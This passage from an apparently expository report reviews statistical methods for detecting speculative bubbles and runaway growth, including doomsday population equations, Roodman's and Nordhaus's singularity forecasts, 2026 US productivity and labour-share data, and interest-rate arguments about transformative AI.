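The tests have given contradictory answers for the recent boom. In *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) applied the generalised test to the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) from January 2017 to January 2025, controlling for market and industry movements in the individual shares. They found bubbles at some point in the index and in all seven companies. Their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), again found clear signs of a bubble in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia.

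Sarkar and Wells found far fewer bubbles when they allowed for changing volatility. Among the seven and five other companies, mostly chipmakers, their test flagged six of twelve in 2022–2026, while the original sup test flagged eleven. For 2018–2020, their test flagged one of eleven and the original flagged ten. The difference may be partly due to thresholds as well as to volatility. With a thousand observations, their rule for dating the start of a bubble requires a statistic of about 0.69, whereas the rule they attribute to the original method requires only about 0.02.

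| Study | Nasdaq | Magnificent Seven companies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues, December 2022 to January 2025 | Bubble | All except Apple |
| Sarkar and Wells, companies 2022–2026 | None in 2020–2026 | Alphabet, Nvidia |
| Chen and colleagues, standard test | None in 2020–2025 | Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla |
| Chen and colleagues, adjusted for technology | None in 2020–2025 | Apple, Tesla |

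No company appears in every row. The periods differ, which explains some of the disagreement (Tesla's strongest run was in 2020–21), but the choice of method clearly determines much of the result. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* argues that these tests are valuable because they date a boom by a rule instead of by a story told afterwards. But with this many defensible rules, an analyst still has plenty of room to pick one that fits a preferred story.

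Even an undisputed explosive share price would be weak evidence of a feedback loop in AI research. Investors could expect high profits because companies everywhere are adopting AI, without any self-sustaining acceleration. Sarkar and Wells connect the run-up in the memory maker Micron, which began in October 2025, with a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. A shortage raises the seller's profits whether buyers use the chips for research or for answering customers' questions. Rising prices can also attract more buyers, who push prices up further, but that loop runs through traders' expectations rather than AI research.

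The absence of an explosive price is also weak evidence against a research loop. If investors became convinced overnight that a loop was coming, share prices would jump once and then might grow at a normal rate. The loop might also benefit customers more than shareholders if competition forced AI companies to pass on their gains.

### A curve that contains its own crash date

The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues developed a method that is supposed to detect feedback directly. In their log-periodic power-law model, traders imitate each other, and the imitation drives prices up faster than exponentially until a critical time t_c, when a crash is most likely:

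ln p(t) = A + B · (t_c − t)^m + C · (t_c − t)^m · cos(ω · ln(t_c − t) − φ)

If B is negative and m is between zero and one, the price stays finite at t_c but its growth rate becomes infinite. The cosine adds waves that get shorter as t_c approaches. If ω is about 9, each wave lasts half as long as the previous one, so peaks might come eight, four, two and one months before the critical time. An analyst fits all seven parameters to past prices and uses the fitted t_c as the forecast.

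Sornette's group deserves credit for publishing forecasts in advance. *The Chinese Equity Bubble*, by Bastiaensen and colleagues, gave 17 to 27 July 2009 as the most likely period for a crash in Shanghai. It was published on 10 July and came close, as the index peaked on 4 August and fell by about a fifth in two weeks. An earlier forecast did badly. *The US 2000–2002 Market Descent* (2002), by Sornette and Zhou, used a version of the model for falling markets to forecast a severe decline in the S&P 500 from around the start of 2003 into the first half of 2004, but the index rose by 26 per cent in 2003.

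Individual hits and misses like these can't establish a success rate, because outsiders don't know how many fits the researchers looked at before publishing one. To address this, Sornette's group started the Financial Bubble Experiment in November 2009. It sealed its forecasts, published a digital fingerprint of each file and opened the files six months later, so it couldn't change a forecast or quietly drop one.

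Critics have focused on how the model is fitted to prices. In *Prediction Accuracy and Sloppiness of Log-Periodic Functions* (2013), Brée, Challet and Peirano showed that the quality of the fit depends strongly on some combinations of parameters and hardly at all on others, including the critical time. Very different crash dates can therefore fit the same prices almost equally well. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2006), Chang and Feigenbaum examined the months before the 1987 crash, one of the model's best-known cases, and found that the prices contained almost no information about the frequency of the waves. When they left the probability of a crash out of the calculation, a model without waves explained the prices better.

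A good fit therefore gives little support to the imitation explanation, and even less to a particular date. The evidence would be weaker for AI, where nobody has daily data.

### Counting how many events trigger others

The other method for detecting feedback looks at the timing of events. In a Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, every event temporarily raises the chance of further events:

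λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − t_i)

The rate of events at time t is λ. It starts from a base rate μ, which covers events with outside causes such as news, and each earlier event, at time t_i, adds an amount φ that fades over time. The area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of events that one event triggers directly. Burtsev's reproduction number for AI research is the same idea. When n is 0.7, one outside event leads on average to 1/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 events in total, and 70 per cent of all events are responses to other events. At 0.9, the total is 10. When n is one or more, cascades no longer have a finite average size.

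*Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) estimated the ratio for price changes in S&P 500 futures. It rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 on, which suggested that markets were increasingly reacting to their own price changes. *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) studied the same contract but allowed an event's influence to fade over days instead of moments, and found a ratio close to one throughout 1998–2011. If this is right, feedback was near the critical level for the whole period and had not risen.

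Filimonov and Sornette replied in 2015 with *Apparent Criticality and Calibration Issues in the Hawkes Self-Excited Point Process Model*. They simulated independent events, so the true branching ratio was zero, but changed the base rate from time to time. When they fitted a Hawkes process in which each event's influence fades slowly, they got a ratio close to one.

For example, suppose independent events arrive at a rate of one an hour in one month and ten an hour in the next. The average over both months is 5.5 an hour. But most events happen in the busy month, so on average each event is followed by about 9.2 others within an hour. A model with a constant base rate can fit this excess only by treating events as triggering each other.

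The reply doesn't prove that markets are far from the critical level, and it came from researchers with an earlier result to defend. But it does show that an estimate near one isn't enough to distinguish strong feedback from a change in an outside influence. The same problem would arise in AI if a laboratory opened a new data centre during the period being measured. Its code changes or published improvements would come faster and cluster in time, and the estimated branching ratio would rise even if none of them led to another.

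### What applies to AI research

Some of these difficulties are specific to markets. Traders buy as soon as they expect a rise, which makes price changes hard to predict and a unit root a natural null hypothesis. In AI capability data, a measurement error in one quarter's score doesn't carry over to the next, so a steady trend with temporary noise is often a better null. The usual critical values would then probably produce fewer false alarms but longer delays in detection. Expecting a breakthrough next year also doesn't raise capability today, so the anticipation that distorted the test's results in Chen and colleagues' simulations is mostly absent.

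AI capability also doesn't crash the way asset prices do, so the original test's main weakness, that a collapse hides later booms, matters much less for AI. An analyst can therefore keep some statistical power by not searching over every starting point. But there will be no crash to show afterwards whether a signal was right.

Changing volatility is also a problem in AI, because benchmarks become noisier when only a few of their tasks are still hard enough to separate the best models. The wild bootstrap, which multiplies the observed changes by random numbers, is of limited help when the series is short. Harvey and colleagues had at least 168 observations of each commodity, whereas a dozen quarterly changes would give only a rough estimate of the results that chance alone could produce.

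Technology that speeds up growth for a while and then matures is also a likely source of false positives, with or without investors, because growth at first curves upwards just as it would in a feedback loop. An analyst who subtracts the effect of chips and staff faces the same asymmetry as Chen and colleagues, since finding no acceleration in what remains may only mean that the loop ran through investment.

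The easiest safeguard is to set and publish the series, the number of past changes, the smallest window and the alarm threshold before the data arrive. A laboratory that doesn't want to reveal its internal measurements could publish a digital fingerprint of its forecasts now and the forecasts themselves later, as Sornette's group did.

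## Runaway-growth forecasts from population, output and technology data

Some forecasters have looked for self-reinforcing growth in data that cover centuries instead of decades. *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* is the most famous attempt, published in *Science* in 1960 by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They calculated that world population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had over the previous two thousand years.

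### The doomsday equation

Crowding slows the growth of many animal populations. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the opposite for humans, because people who communicate can cooperate against hazards in their environment. In their equation, the growth rate rises with the population N:

dN/dt = a · N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got

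N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent k is 0.99, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population. In the growth models above, this corresponds to a total elasticity of about 2.

The curve was typically within about 7 per cent of the estimates. Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years using the population evidence of his time. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that the exact day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday) and that von Foerster's article gave a margin of error of five and a half years.

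For 1960, the time left is 66.87 years, and 66.87^0.99 is about 64.1, so the equation gives 179/64.1 ≈ 2.8 billion people. The actual population was about 3 billion. For 2020, the equation gives 179/6.74 ≈ 26.6 billion, but the actual population was about 7.8 billion. The table below covers the years in between, using the dates at which the population reached each billion, from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001).

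| Year | Actual population (billions) | Equation (billions) | Actual yearly growth since the row above | Equation's yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | | |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 26.6 | 1.3% | 6.8% |

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that the growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Yet the population stayed above the equation's curve until the 1990s, because it had grown faster than the equation required in the 1960s and early 1970s and took another two decades to lose that lead. Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up to the article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was still ahead that year, but its growth rate had been falling for nearly twenty years.

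This probably explains why later writers disagree about when the equation failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence to the late 1970s, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Similarly, an analyst who compares AI capability scores with a forecast curve may find that they still fit it for years after the process behind the curve has changed. The growth rate would show the change sooner.

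The equation failed because people chose to have fewer children, which Cohen says von Foerster had not allowed for. The equation did leave this out, but the article discussed the possibility and proposed holding population constant by cutting the average family to slightly more than two children. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that von Foerster never expected the doomsday and thought some form of control would prevent it.

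Physics offers a more general reason to distrust such an equation near its singularity. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola as an approximation to a model of positive feedback. The approximation is valid only while the feedback is weak, so it breaks down as the singularity approaches and the feedback becomes strong. But the full model diverges even sooner, so this breakdown can't explain why population growth slowed.

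### Moving the date

Later researchers refitted the curve, which postponed the singularity and made the failure harder to see. *Hominid evolution* (2010) moved the date to about 2040 and found no clear deviation from the formula. Its curve, 240/(2040 − t) billion people, gives 6 billion for 2000, which is close to the actual figure, but 8 billion for 2010, which is a billion too many. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that the data constrain the date only loosely, since a singularity around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

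Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, tested the shape more directly by plotting 1/N against time, where N is population. On this plot, a simple hyperbola is a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. He found such a line from about 1700 to 2000, reaching zero in 2030. Before 1700, population followed a slower curve whose singularity would have come in 3130. If he is right, an analyst in 1700 could not have predicted the modern date even from perfect records.

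His method also makes a slowdown hard to see. With his published parameters, the hyperbola gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, compared with an actual 6.1 billion. That difference is tiny on a chart of 1/N, because the chart compresses the recent, large values of N, where a slowdown first appears, into a narrow strip near zero.

Yakovenko forecast a population peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of a singularity. By October 2026 the world already had about 8.3 billion people, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The excess may be smaller than it looks, because Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations' figures. Still, a good fit to the past slowdown does not make a curve safer to extrapolate than one that fits the earlier acceleration.

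### From population to ideas and output

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gave the pattern an economic explanation. More people produce more ideas, and better techniques feed more people, who produce still more ideas. If the food supply limits population, the population growth rate should be roughly proportional to population, and Kremer found this in estimates going back a million years. He also compared regions that had no contact with each other after the last ice age, and found faster progress in those that started with more people. Kremer's model let population growth fall once people became rich, so he did not forecast a doomsday. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) points out that without that fall, growth rates would have become infinite early in this century.

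Johansen and Sornette estimated that the singularity would occur in 2052, plus or minus ten years. They used population and world output from year 0 to 1998, the Dow Jones share index from 1790 and several other share indices. A simple power law gave 2078 for the population singularity. Adding the shrinking waves of the log-periodic model described in the previous section moved the best estimate to 2056.

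The margin of ten years is much too narrow. To get it, Johansen and Sornette refitted the population curve to eight versions of the same series, adding or removing a few points at either end. Seven versions roughly agreed, but the eighth, which ended in 1970, did not, and the range excludes it. That version was the only one with no data from after the peak in population growth, so it was the closest to a real forecast.

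They knew that growth had already slowed and took the slowdown as a sign that the world was entering a transition around the singularity. This makes the population forecast hard to refute, because both acceleration and deceleration can be taken as support for it. Their Dow forecast was easier to check. The fitted curve reached 36,000–40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index reached 36,000 in November 2021 and 40,000 in May 2024. A delay of a few years is respectable for a forecast made around 2000, but that part of the curve required ordinary growth of about 7 per cent a year. The rise to 100,000 required growth to accelerate to about 15 per cent a year, which did not happen.

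Roodman fitted a stochastic model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He estimates that the growth rate is proportional to output to the power of about 0.55, equivalent to a total elasticity of 1.55. Starting from 2019, the model's median explosion date is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. Starting from 10,000 BC, the median is 1527. Some simulated histories explode thousands of years before others, so the 2047 estimate looks precise because it assumes that the economy is already far along the curve and that the model has the right structure.

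Roodman tested the model, which projects explosive growth from the long-run trend, by fitting it only to earlier data and forecasting the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, so the model underestimated the Industrial Revolution, the largest acceleration on record. Since 1990 it has overestimated growth four times in a row.

It is too early to check the forecast that output becomes infinite in 2047. On the fitted power-law line, output rises from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037, an average of about 11 per cent a year. World output has been growing by about 3 per cent a year. Roodman treats the predicted infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable over the long run and could also implode. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion.

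### How much the ancient data can support

Garfinkel found very little evidence that growth followed a hyperbola before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. He also thinks that Kremer's model exaggerates innovation's role in earlier growth, and that it may no longer predict a hyperbola when researchers estimate one of its main parameters from newer data.

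Whether population growth appears to accelerate can depend on a single ancient estimate. Suppose there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 300 million in AD 1 and 600 million in 1600, in line with the figures used by Roodman and by Johansen and Sornette. Population then grew at the same average rate, 0.043 per cent a year, before and after AD 1. If the true figure for AD 1 was 200 million, growth averaged 0.039 per cent a year before and 0.069 per cent after, an increase of three quarters.

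The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that an error of this size would remove the apparent acceleration. He still preferred continuous acceleration to a few separate steps, because growth also sped up after 1500, when the data are better. He added that a model with several steps has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman said that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether growth is proportional to output. Any positive exponent, including Roodman's own 0.55, still produces a singularity. But Roodman also found it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and that all the episodes are over.

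Garfinkel's objection weakens the case for a smooth curve more than the case for feedback. It is hard to deny that larger populations produced more inventors and that better farming fed more people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth accelerated over the long run because labour, capital and technology could all accumulate together. After the demographic transition, in which birth rates fall as countries become richer, extra output no longer produced extra people. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years.

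The feedback loop lost its link from output to more researchers, which lowered the total elasticity relative to the threshold even though ideas had not run out. AI could restore that link if companies can spend output on chips to run more AI researchers. The historical record can't show how strong the restored link would be.

### Technologies that improve faster than exponentially

Information technology has a similar loop, since engineers use computers to design better computers. The investor Steve Jurvetson makes this point in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) and adds that depressions and world wars made little difference to the long-term trend in computing power.

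Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether the trend is really exponential. They took six measures, covering data storage, transmission and calculation and the cost of each. Five of the series began in the nineteenth century. They kept only the observations that set a new record, and fitted

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary exponential growth. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by 0.69 × |λ| years every year until it reaches zero, at a finite-time singularity. Suppose the doubling time is now two years. With λ at −0.1, the singularity is 29 years away, and with λ at −0.05 it is 58 years away.

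All six estimates of λ were significantly below zero, so Nagy and colleagues rejected exponential growth. But they could not show that growth was hyperbolic. After a penalty for the extra parameters, two exponentials joined at a break fitted five of the six measures slightly better than a hyperbola did, but the differences were too small to decide between them. The economist William Nordhaus had already found a break in computing speeds around the Second World War. The singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful. Nagy and colleagues also warned that even curves that fit past data well may not predict the future.

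Even a true hyperbola would not establish self-sustaining acceleration here, because the research effort behind chips also grew enormously. Later evidence gives little support even to continuing acceleration. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* found that computation per dollar was still growing exponentially, while growth in memory capacity per dollar was slowing. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested forecasts for many technologies. It found that assuming costs fall exponentially over time gave forecasts almost as good as those from Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two laws are indistinguishable when production also grows exponentially, so an analyst can't tell from even a very regular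 trend whether time or production is driving it.

### The early part of an S-curve

Many technologies follow an S-curve, with slow early progress, a rapid middle and a levelling-off near some limit. Yakovenko sets the standard equation for such a curve beside its explosive mirror image:

- growth rate with a ceiling = r · (1 − N/M)
- growth rate with positive feedback = r · (1 + N/M)

Here r is the initial growth rate. M is the ceiling in the equation that has one, and in the other it is the size at which feedback doubles the initial growth rate. If r is 20 per cent and N is 5 per cent of M, the growth rate is 19 per cent with the ceiling and 21 per cent with feedback, a difference that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. When N reaches half of M, the rates are 10 and 30 per cent.

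This simple S-curve never bends upwards on a logarithmic scale, because its growth rate is highest at the beginning. It looks explosive only on a chart of raw numbers. A succession of S-curves, however, can mislead even an analyst who uses logarithms. When a fast-growing technology takes over from one that has levelled off, the growth rate of their combined total rises, although neither technology's own growth rate does. The two firms' combined revenue in the first section accelerates for the same reason. The total's growth rate falls again once the new technology nears its limit.

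Processor clock speeds show how abruptly a run of rapid growth can end. The IBM PC of 1981 ran at just under 5 million cycles a second, and by 2002 Intel sold a chip that ran at 3 billion, more than 600 times as fast. In the more than two decades since, the fastest desktop chips have only about doubled that speed, because faster switching produces too much heat. Designers put several processors on each chip instead, so other measures of computing power kept rising. An analyst would have had to follow both clock speed and total computing power to see that one had reached a limit while computing as a whole still progressed.

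### What went wrong in each case

| Forecast or claim | Evidence | Outcome so far | Main cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues: infinite population in 2026 | 24 population estimates over two millennia | About 8.3 billion people | Birth rates fell |
| Kremer's trend, if extended: infinite growth early this century | Population estimates over a million years | Population growth has halved since 1968 | Birth rates fell; ancient data were weak |
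| Johansen and Sornette: transition in 2052 ± 10, Dow at 100,000 in 2026 | Population, output and share prices | Population growth slowed; the Dow fell short | A flexible curve, few population data |
| *Hominid evolution*: singularity around 2040 | Population up to 2000 | A billion too high by 2010 | Refitting hid the slowdown |
| Roodman: explosion in 2047 ± 16 | World output over 12,000 years | Open, but growth is far below the fitted line | Possibly the lost link from output to people |
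| Nagy and colleagues: faster-than-exponential progress, no usable date | Six measures of information technology | Mixed | Several curves fit almost equally well |

The population forecasts were based on a real feedback loop and the assumption that all of its links would last. The Dow forecast failed differently, by extending a flexible curve without independent evidence that the process behind it would continue to accelerate. If an AI forecast is based on a feedback loop, analysts need to check each link regularly, such as whether better models still make researchers more productive and whether extra revenue still buys extra chips. They have no comparable links to check if the forecast only extends a curve.

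The failures in the table do not show that methods like these are nearly always wrong. Any forecast of a literal infinity is bound to be wrong, so a 100 per cent failure rate on that point does not measure how often acceleration is real. The cases are also famous partly because they were dramatic, and nobody has a list of all the growth curves that researchers fitted, including those that proved accurate and those that no one published.

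The cases are also not independent. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so researchers can estimate early world output largely by multiplying population by a fixed income per person. Roodman's first figure, for example, is 4 million people times $400 each. Johansen and Sornette took their output series from the economist Bradford DeLong, as did AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which also finds growth rates rising with the size of the economy. Similar dates from population and output are therefore much weaker confirmation than they seem.

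The error rate would also depend on when someone scores the forecasts. Von Foerster's equation underestimated population growth from 1960 to 1974. From 1960 to 1987, both the predicted and actual increases were 1.67-fold. From 1960 to 2020, the equation predicted a 9.5-fold increase, but the actual increase was 2.6-fold.

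## Signals in productivity, factor shares and interest rates

Roodman and the other forecasters in the previous section looked for runaway growth in population or output. The economist William Nordhaus worked out what else should change in an economy heading for such growth. His paper circulated from 2015 and appeared in a journal in 2021. A revised draft, Nordhaus (2017), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines the singularity as the time when output growth passes 20 per cent a year and sets out tests for whether it is near.

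### Why substitution decides the matter

Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. But production also needs labour, energy and materials, so cheap computing can cause runaway growth only if it can replace these inputs.

His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", whose productivity rises at a constant rate h. Output then grows at

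g_Y = α · (h + g_K) + (1 − α) · g_L

where g_K and g_L are the growth rates of capital and labour, and α is capital's share of income. Whether α rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measured earlier how easily computing power can replace researchers. Suppose capital earns 40 per cent of income, and the amount of effective capital per worker (its quantity times its productivity) rises tenfold. With a constant σ of 1.25, capital's share rises to 51 per cent. With a σ of 0.8, it falls to 27 per cent, because the scarce input, labour, captures most of the gain.

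If σ stays above one, α approaches one and labour no longer limits growth. Capital then produces more capital, which is more productive every year, so growth accelerates without limit. If σ stays below one, computing eventually becomes almost free and hardly matters, and growth in output per person sinks towards zero. In Nordhaus's simulation, with a fixed workforce, h at 10 per cent and σ at 1.25, growth explodes after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200 per cent a year, although workers' share of income is tiny.

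The economist Robin Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model* that innovation in this model never speeds up. Its explosive growth comes from investment and substitution, so the tests are for the economic loop described with the growth models. AI research could cross its own threshold for self-reinforcing feedback while every test stayed negative.

Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest, which would raise overall growth, though not without limit. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, those goods had slightly lost share, which lowered growth by about 0.1 per cent a year.

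### Six tests, two weak passes

The 2017 draft applies six tests to production in the United States, using data up to about 2015.

| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of an approaching singularity | What he found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above one | Close to one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
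| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Rising, mainly through intellectual property such as software | Positive |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rising, if statistics miss the improvement in computers | No broad rise | Negative |

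The last test addresses a complaint from Silicon Valley that official statistics miss much of the benefit of digital technology. If the statistics understated the improvement in computers, industries that use computers would appear to produce more output from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this.

A summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online forum discussion, also lists six tests, but it replaces the elasticity of substitution and mismeasurement with cheaper capital goods and faster wage growth. A participant in the same discussion counts seven tests, of which five fail. The two that pass are still capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital.

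Nordhaus extended both trends in a straight line. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent. At the recent pace, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. The other trend would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

Linear extrapolation is questionable for a process that is supposed to accelerate. With capital's share at 40 per cent and σ at 1.25, the share rises by about 0.6 points a year if effective capital per worker grows by 12 per cent a year, and by about 1.4 points if it grows by 30 per cent. The date of 2100 therefore assumes that capital won't start growing much faster, which is the point in question.

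Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators based on Nordhaus's, leaves out his test of capital relative to output because the ratio could rise or fall. It may rise at first if machines pile up before they raise output much, but it should eventually fall in an economy that runs on capital, as each unit produces more. Nordhaus's own equations also imply a fall, unless one counts capital in units adjusted for its rising productivity.

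### The American economy in 2026

The Stanford lab kept three of Nordhaus's indicators and added others. In its update of 1 July 2026, it found "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. Two of its twelve series gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral.

The lab grades each series by fitting a trend to data that mostly run from 1997 to 2019, holding that trend flat from 2010, and simulating how far the series might have drifted by chance. A reading above 80 per cent of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95 per cent as strong. A series can therefore score well just by continuing to rise after 2010. The two strong results, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, both continue old upward trends. Chance alone would also produce two or three grades of mild or better, on average, among twelve series that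 had stayed flat.

National productivity figures are noisy. In December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.4 per cent in the second. Its first estimate for the third quarter, a month earlier, was 3.6 per cent. The bureau had also announced 4.9 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, but it now calls the 2026 figure the highest since 2020, so it has presumably revised the 2025 figure down.

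Productivity grew by 2.4 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 per cent since 1947. Growth has thus returned to about its long-run average, and much of that recovery came before AI agents were in wide use. In *Thank Full Employment, Not AI, for Rising Productivity*, the economist J. W. Mason credits full employment instead. He notes that strong wage growth began before productivity accelerated in the 1920s and the 1990s, because expensive labour gave companies a reason to adopt technology that already existed. His explanation fits the latest figures less well, since real hourly pay rose by only 0.7 per cent over the year.

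A modest acceleration would take years to confirm. Suppose quarterly growth, at an annual rate, varies randomly around its trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the trend rises by 1 point. It would take about 36 quarters, or nine years, of data for the rise in average growth to reach twice its standard error.

Labour's share of income has moved more. It fell to 53.8 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025, a record low at the time according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a Commerce Department figure that uses gross domestic income as the denominator instead. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

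Labour's share fell by 1.1 points in three quarters, about three times the pace that Nordhaus extrapolated. If that continued, capital's share would reach 80 per cent in the late 2040s. But three quarters is a very short record, and inflation is a plausible cause of part of the fall. In the second quarter, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7 per cent but fell by 3.1 per cent after inflation, which implies that consumer prices were rising at about 6 per cent. When prices rise faster than wages, labour's share usually drops, with or without AI. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7 per cent over the year, and the national accounts don't show how much of that came from replacing workers.

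### Investment in computing, and its price

Investment is also moving in the direction that would count as evidence of an approaching singularity under Nordhaus's tests. According to the Stanford lab, information-processing equipment's share of business equipment has returned to a level last seen in the early 2000s. Nordhaus had found that share falling, so the trend has reversed, but the earlier peak followed an investment boom that did not lead to a singularity.

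Analysts need prices to interpret such a share. If the price of computing halves and companies buy more than twice as much, their spending rises, which suggests that computing is replacing other inputs. But spending can also rise because computing has become more expensive and companies can't do without it. That happens when σ is below one, the case in which growth does not run away. The shortage of memory for AI chips mentioned earlier would push spending up in this way. The Stanford lab tracks the value of the equipment but has no matching price series, so analysts can't tell from its two equipment and software indicators whether computing is becoming more abundant or more scarce.

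### The argument from interest rates

Productivity and income shares change only after AI has affected the economy. Interest rates could react in advance, because lenders and borrowers care about the future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, should be high if people expect AI to transform the world soon. In a simplified form,

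r = δ + γ · g + p

Here δ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and p is the yearly probability of human extinction. People who expect to be much richer, or to die soon, have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. With δ at 1 per cent, γ at 1, growth at 2 per cent and no extinction risk, the interest rate is 3 per cent. If expected growth rises to 20 per cent, the rate becomes 21 per cent. If growth stays at 2 per cent but the yearly risk of extinction is 5 per cent, the rate becomes 8 per cent.

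Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and his colleagues wrote. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, their later paper, develops the theory. They also compared countries and found that real rates were higher where growth or expected growth was higher.

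The low long-term rates were good evidence that investors did not regard an AI transformation as nearly certain, but they are compatible with a one-in-ten chance. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, show that extinction and extreme abundance affect a bond in the same way, because either would make the repayment worthless to its owner. Their formula implies that a 10 per cent chance of either within 30 years adds only about 0.35 percentage points to a 30-year rate, while a 50 per cent chance adds about 2.3 points and a 90 per cent chance about 8.

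Expectations of transformative AI may not raise interest rates, and could even lower them. News of faster growth can lower rates if it also makes the future much more uncertain, because people save as a precaution. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI will bring valuable new goods that nobody can buy today, people may want to save for them even though they expect to be rich. People who fear a catastrophe may also still save in case they survive, since their savings matter only then.

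Nordhaus predicts that real interest rates will fall to zero as growth accelerates, while Chow and his colleagues predict that they will rise. Nordhaus's prediction is hard to reconcile with his own model, in which each unit of capital produces more every year and should therefore earn a higher return. The Stanford lab expects rates to rise both for that reason and because people will save less.

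Andrews and Farboodi tracked US government bond yields around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or DeepSeek released major models. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still lower 15 trading days later. Yields on inflation-protected bonds behaved similarly. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, the typical release made investors expect slower growth, or made them think extinction or extreme abundance less likely by about 0.13 percentage points a year.

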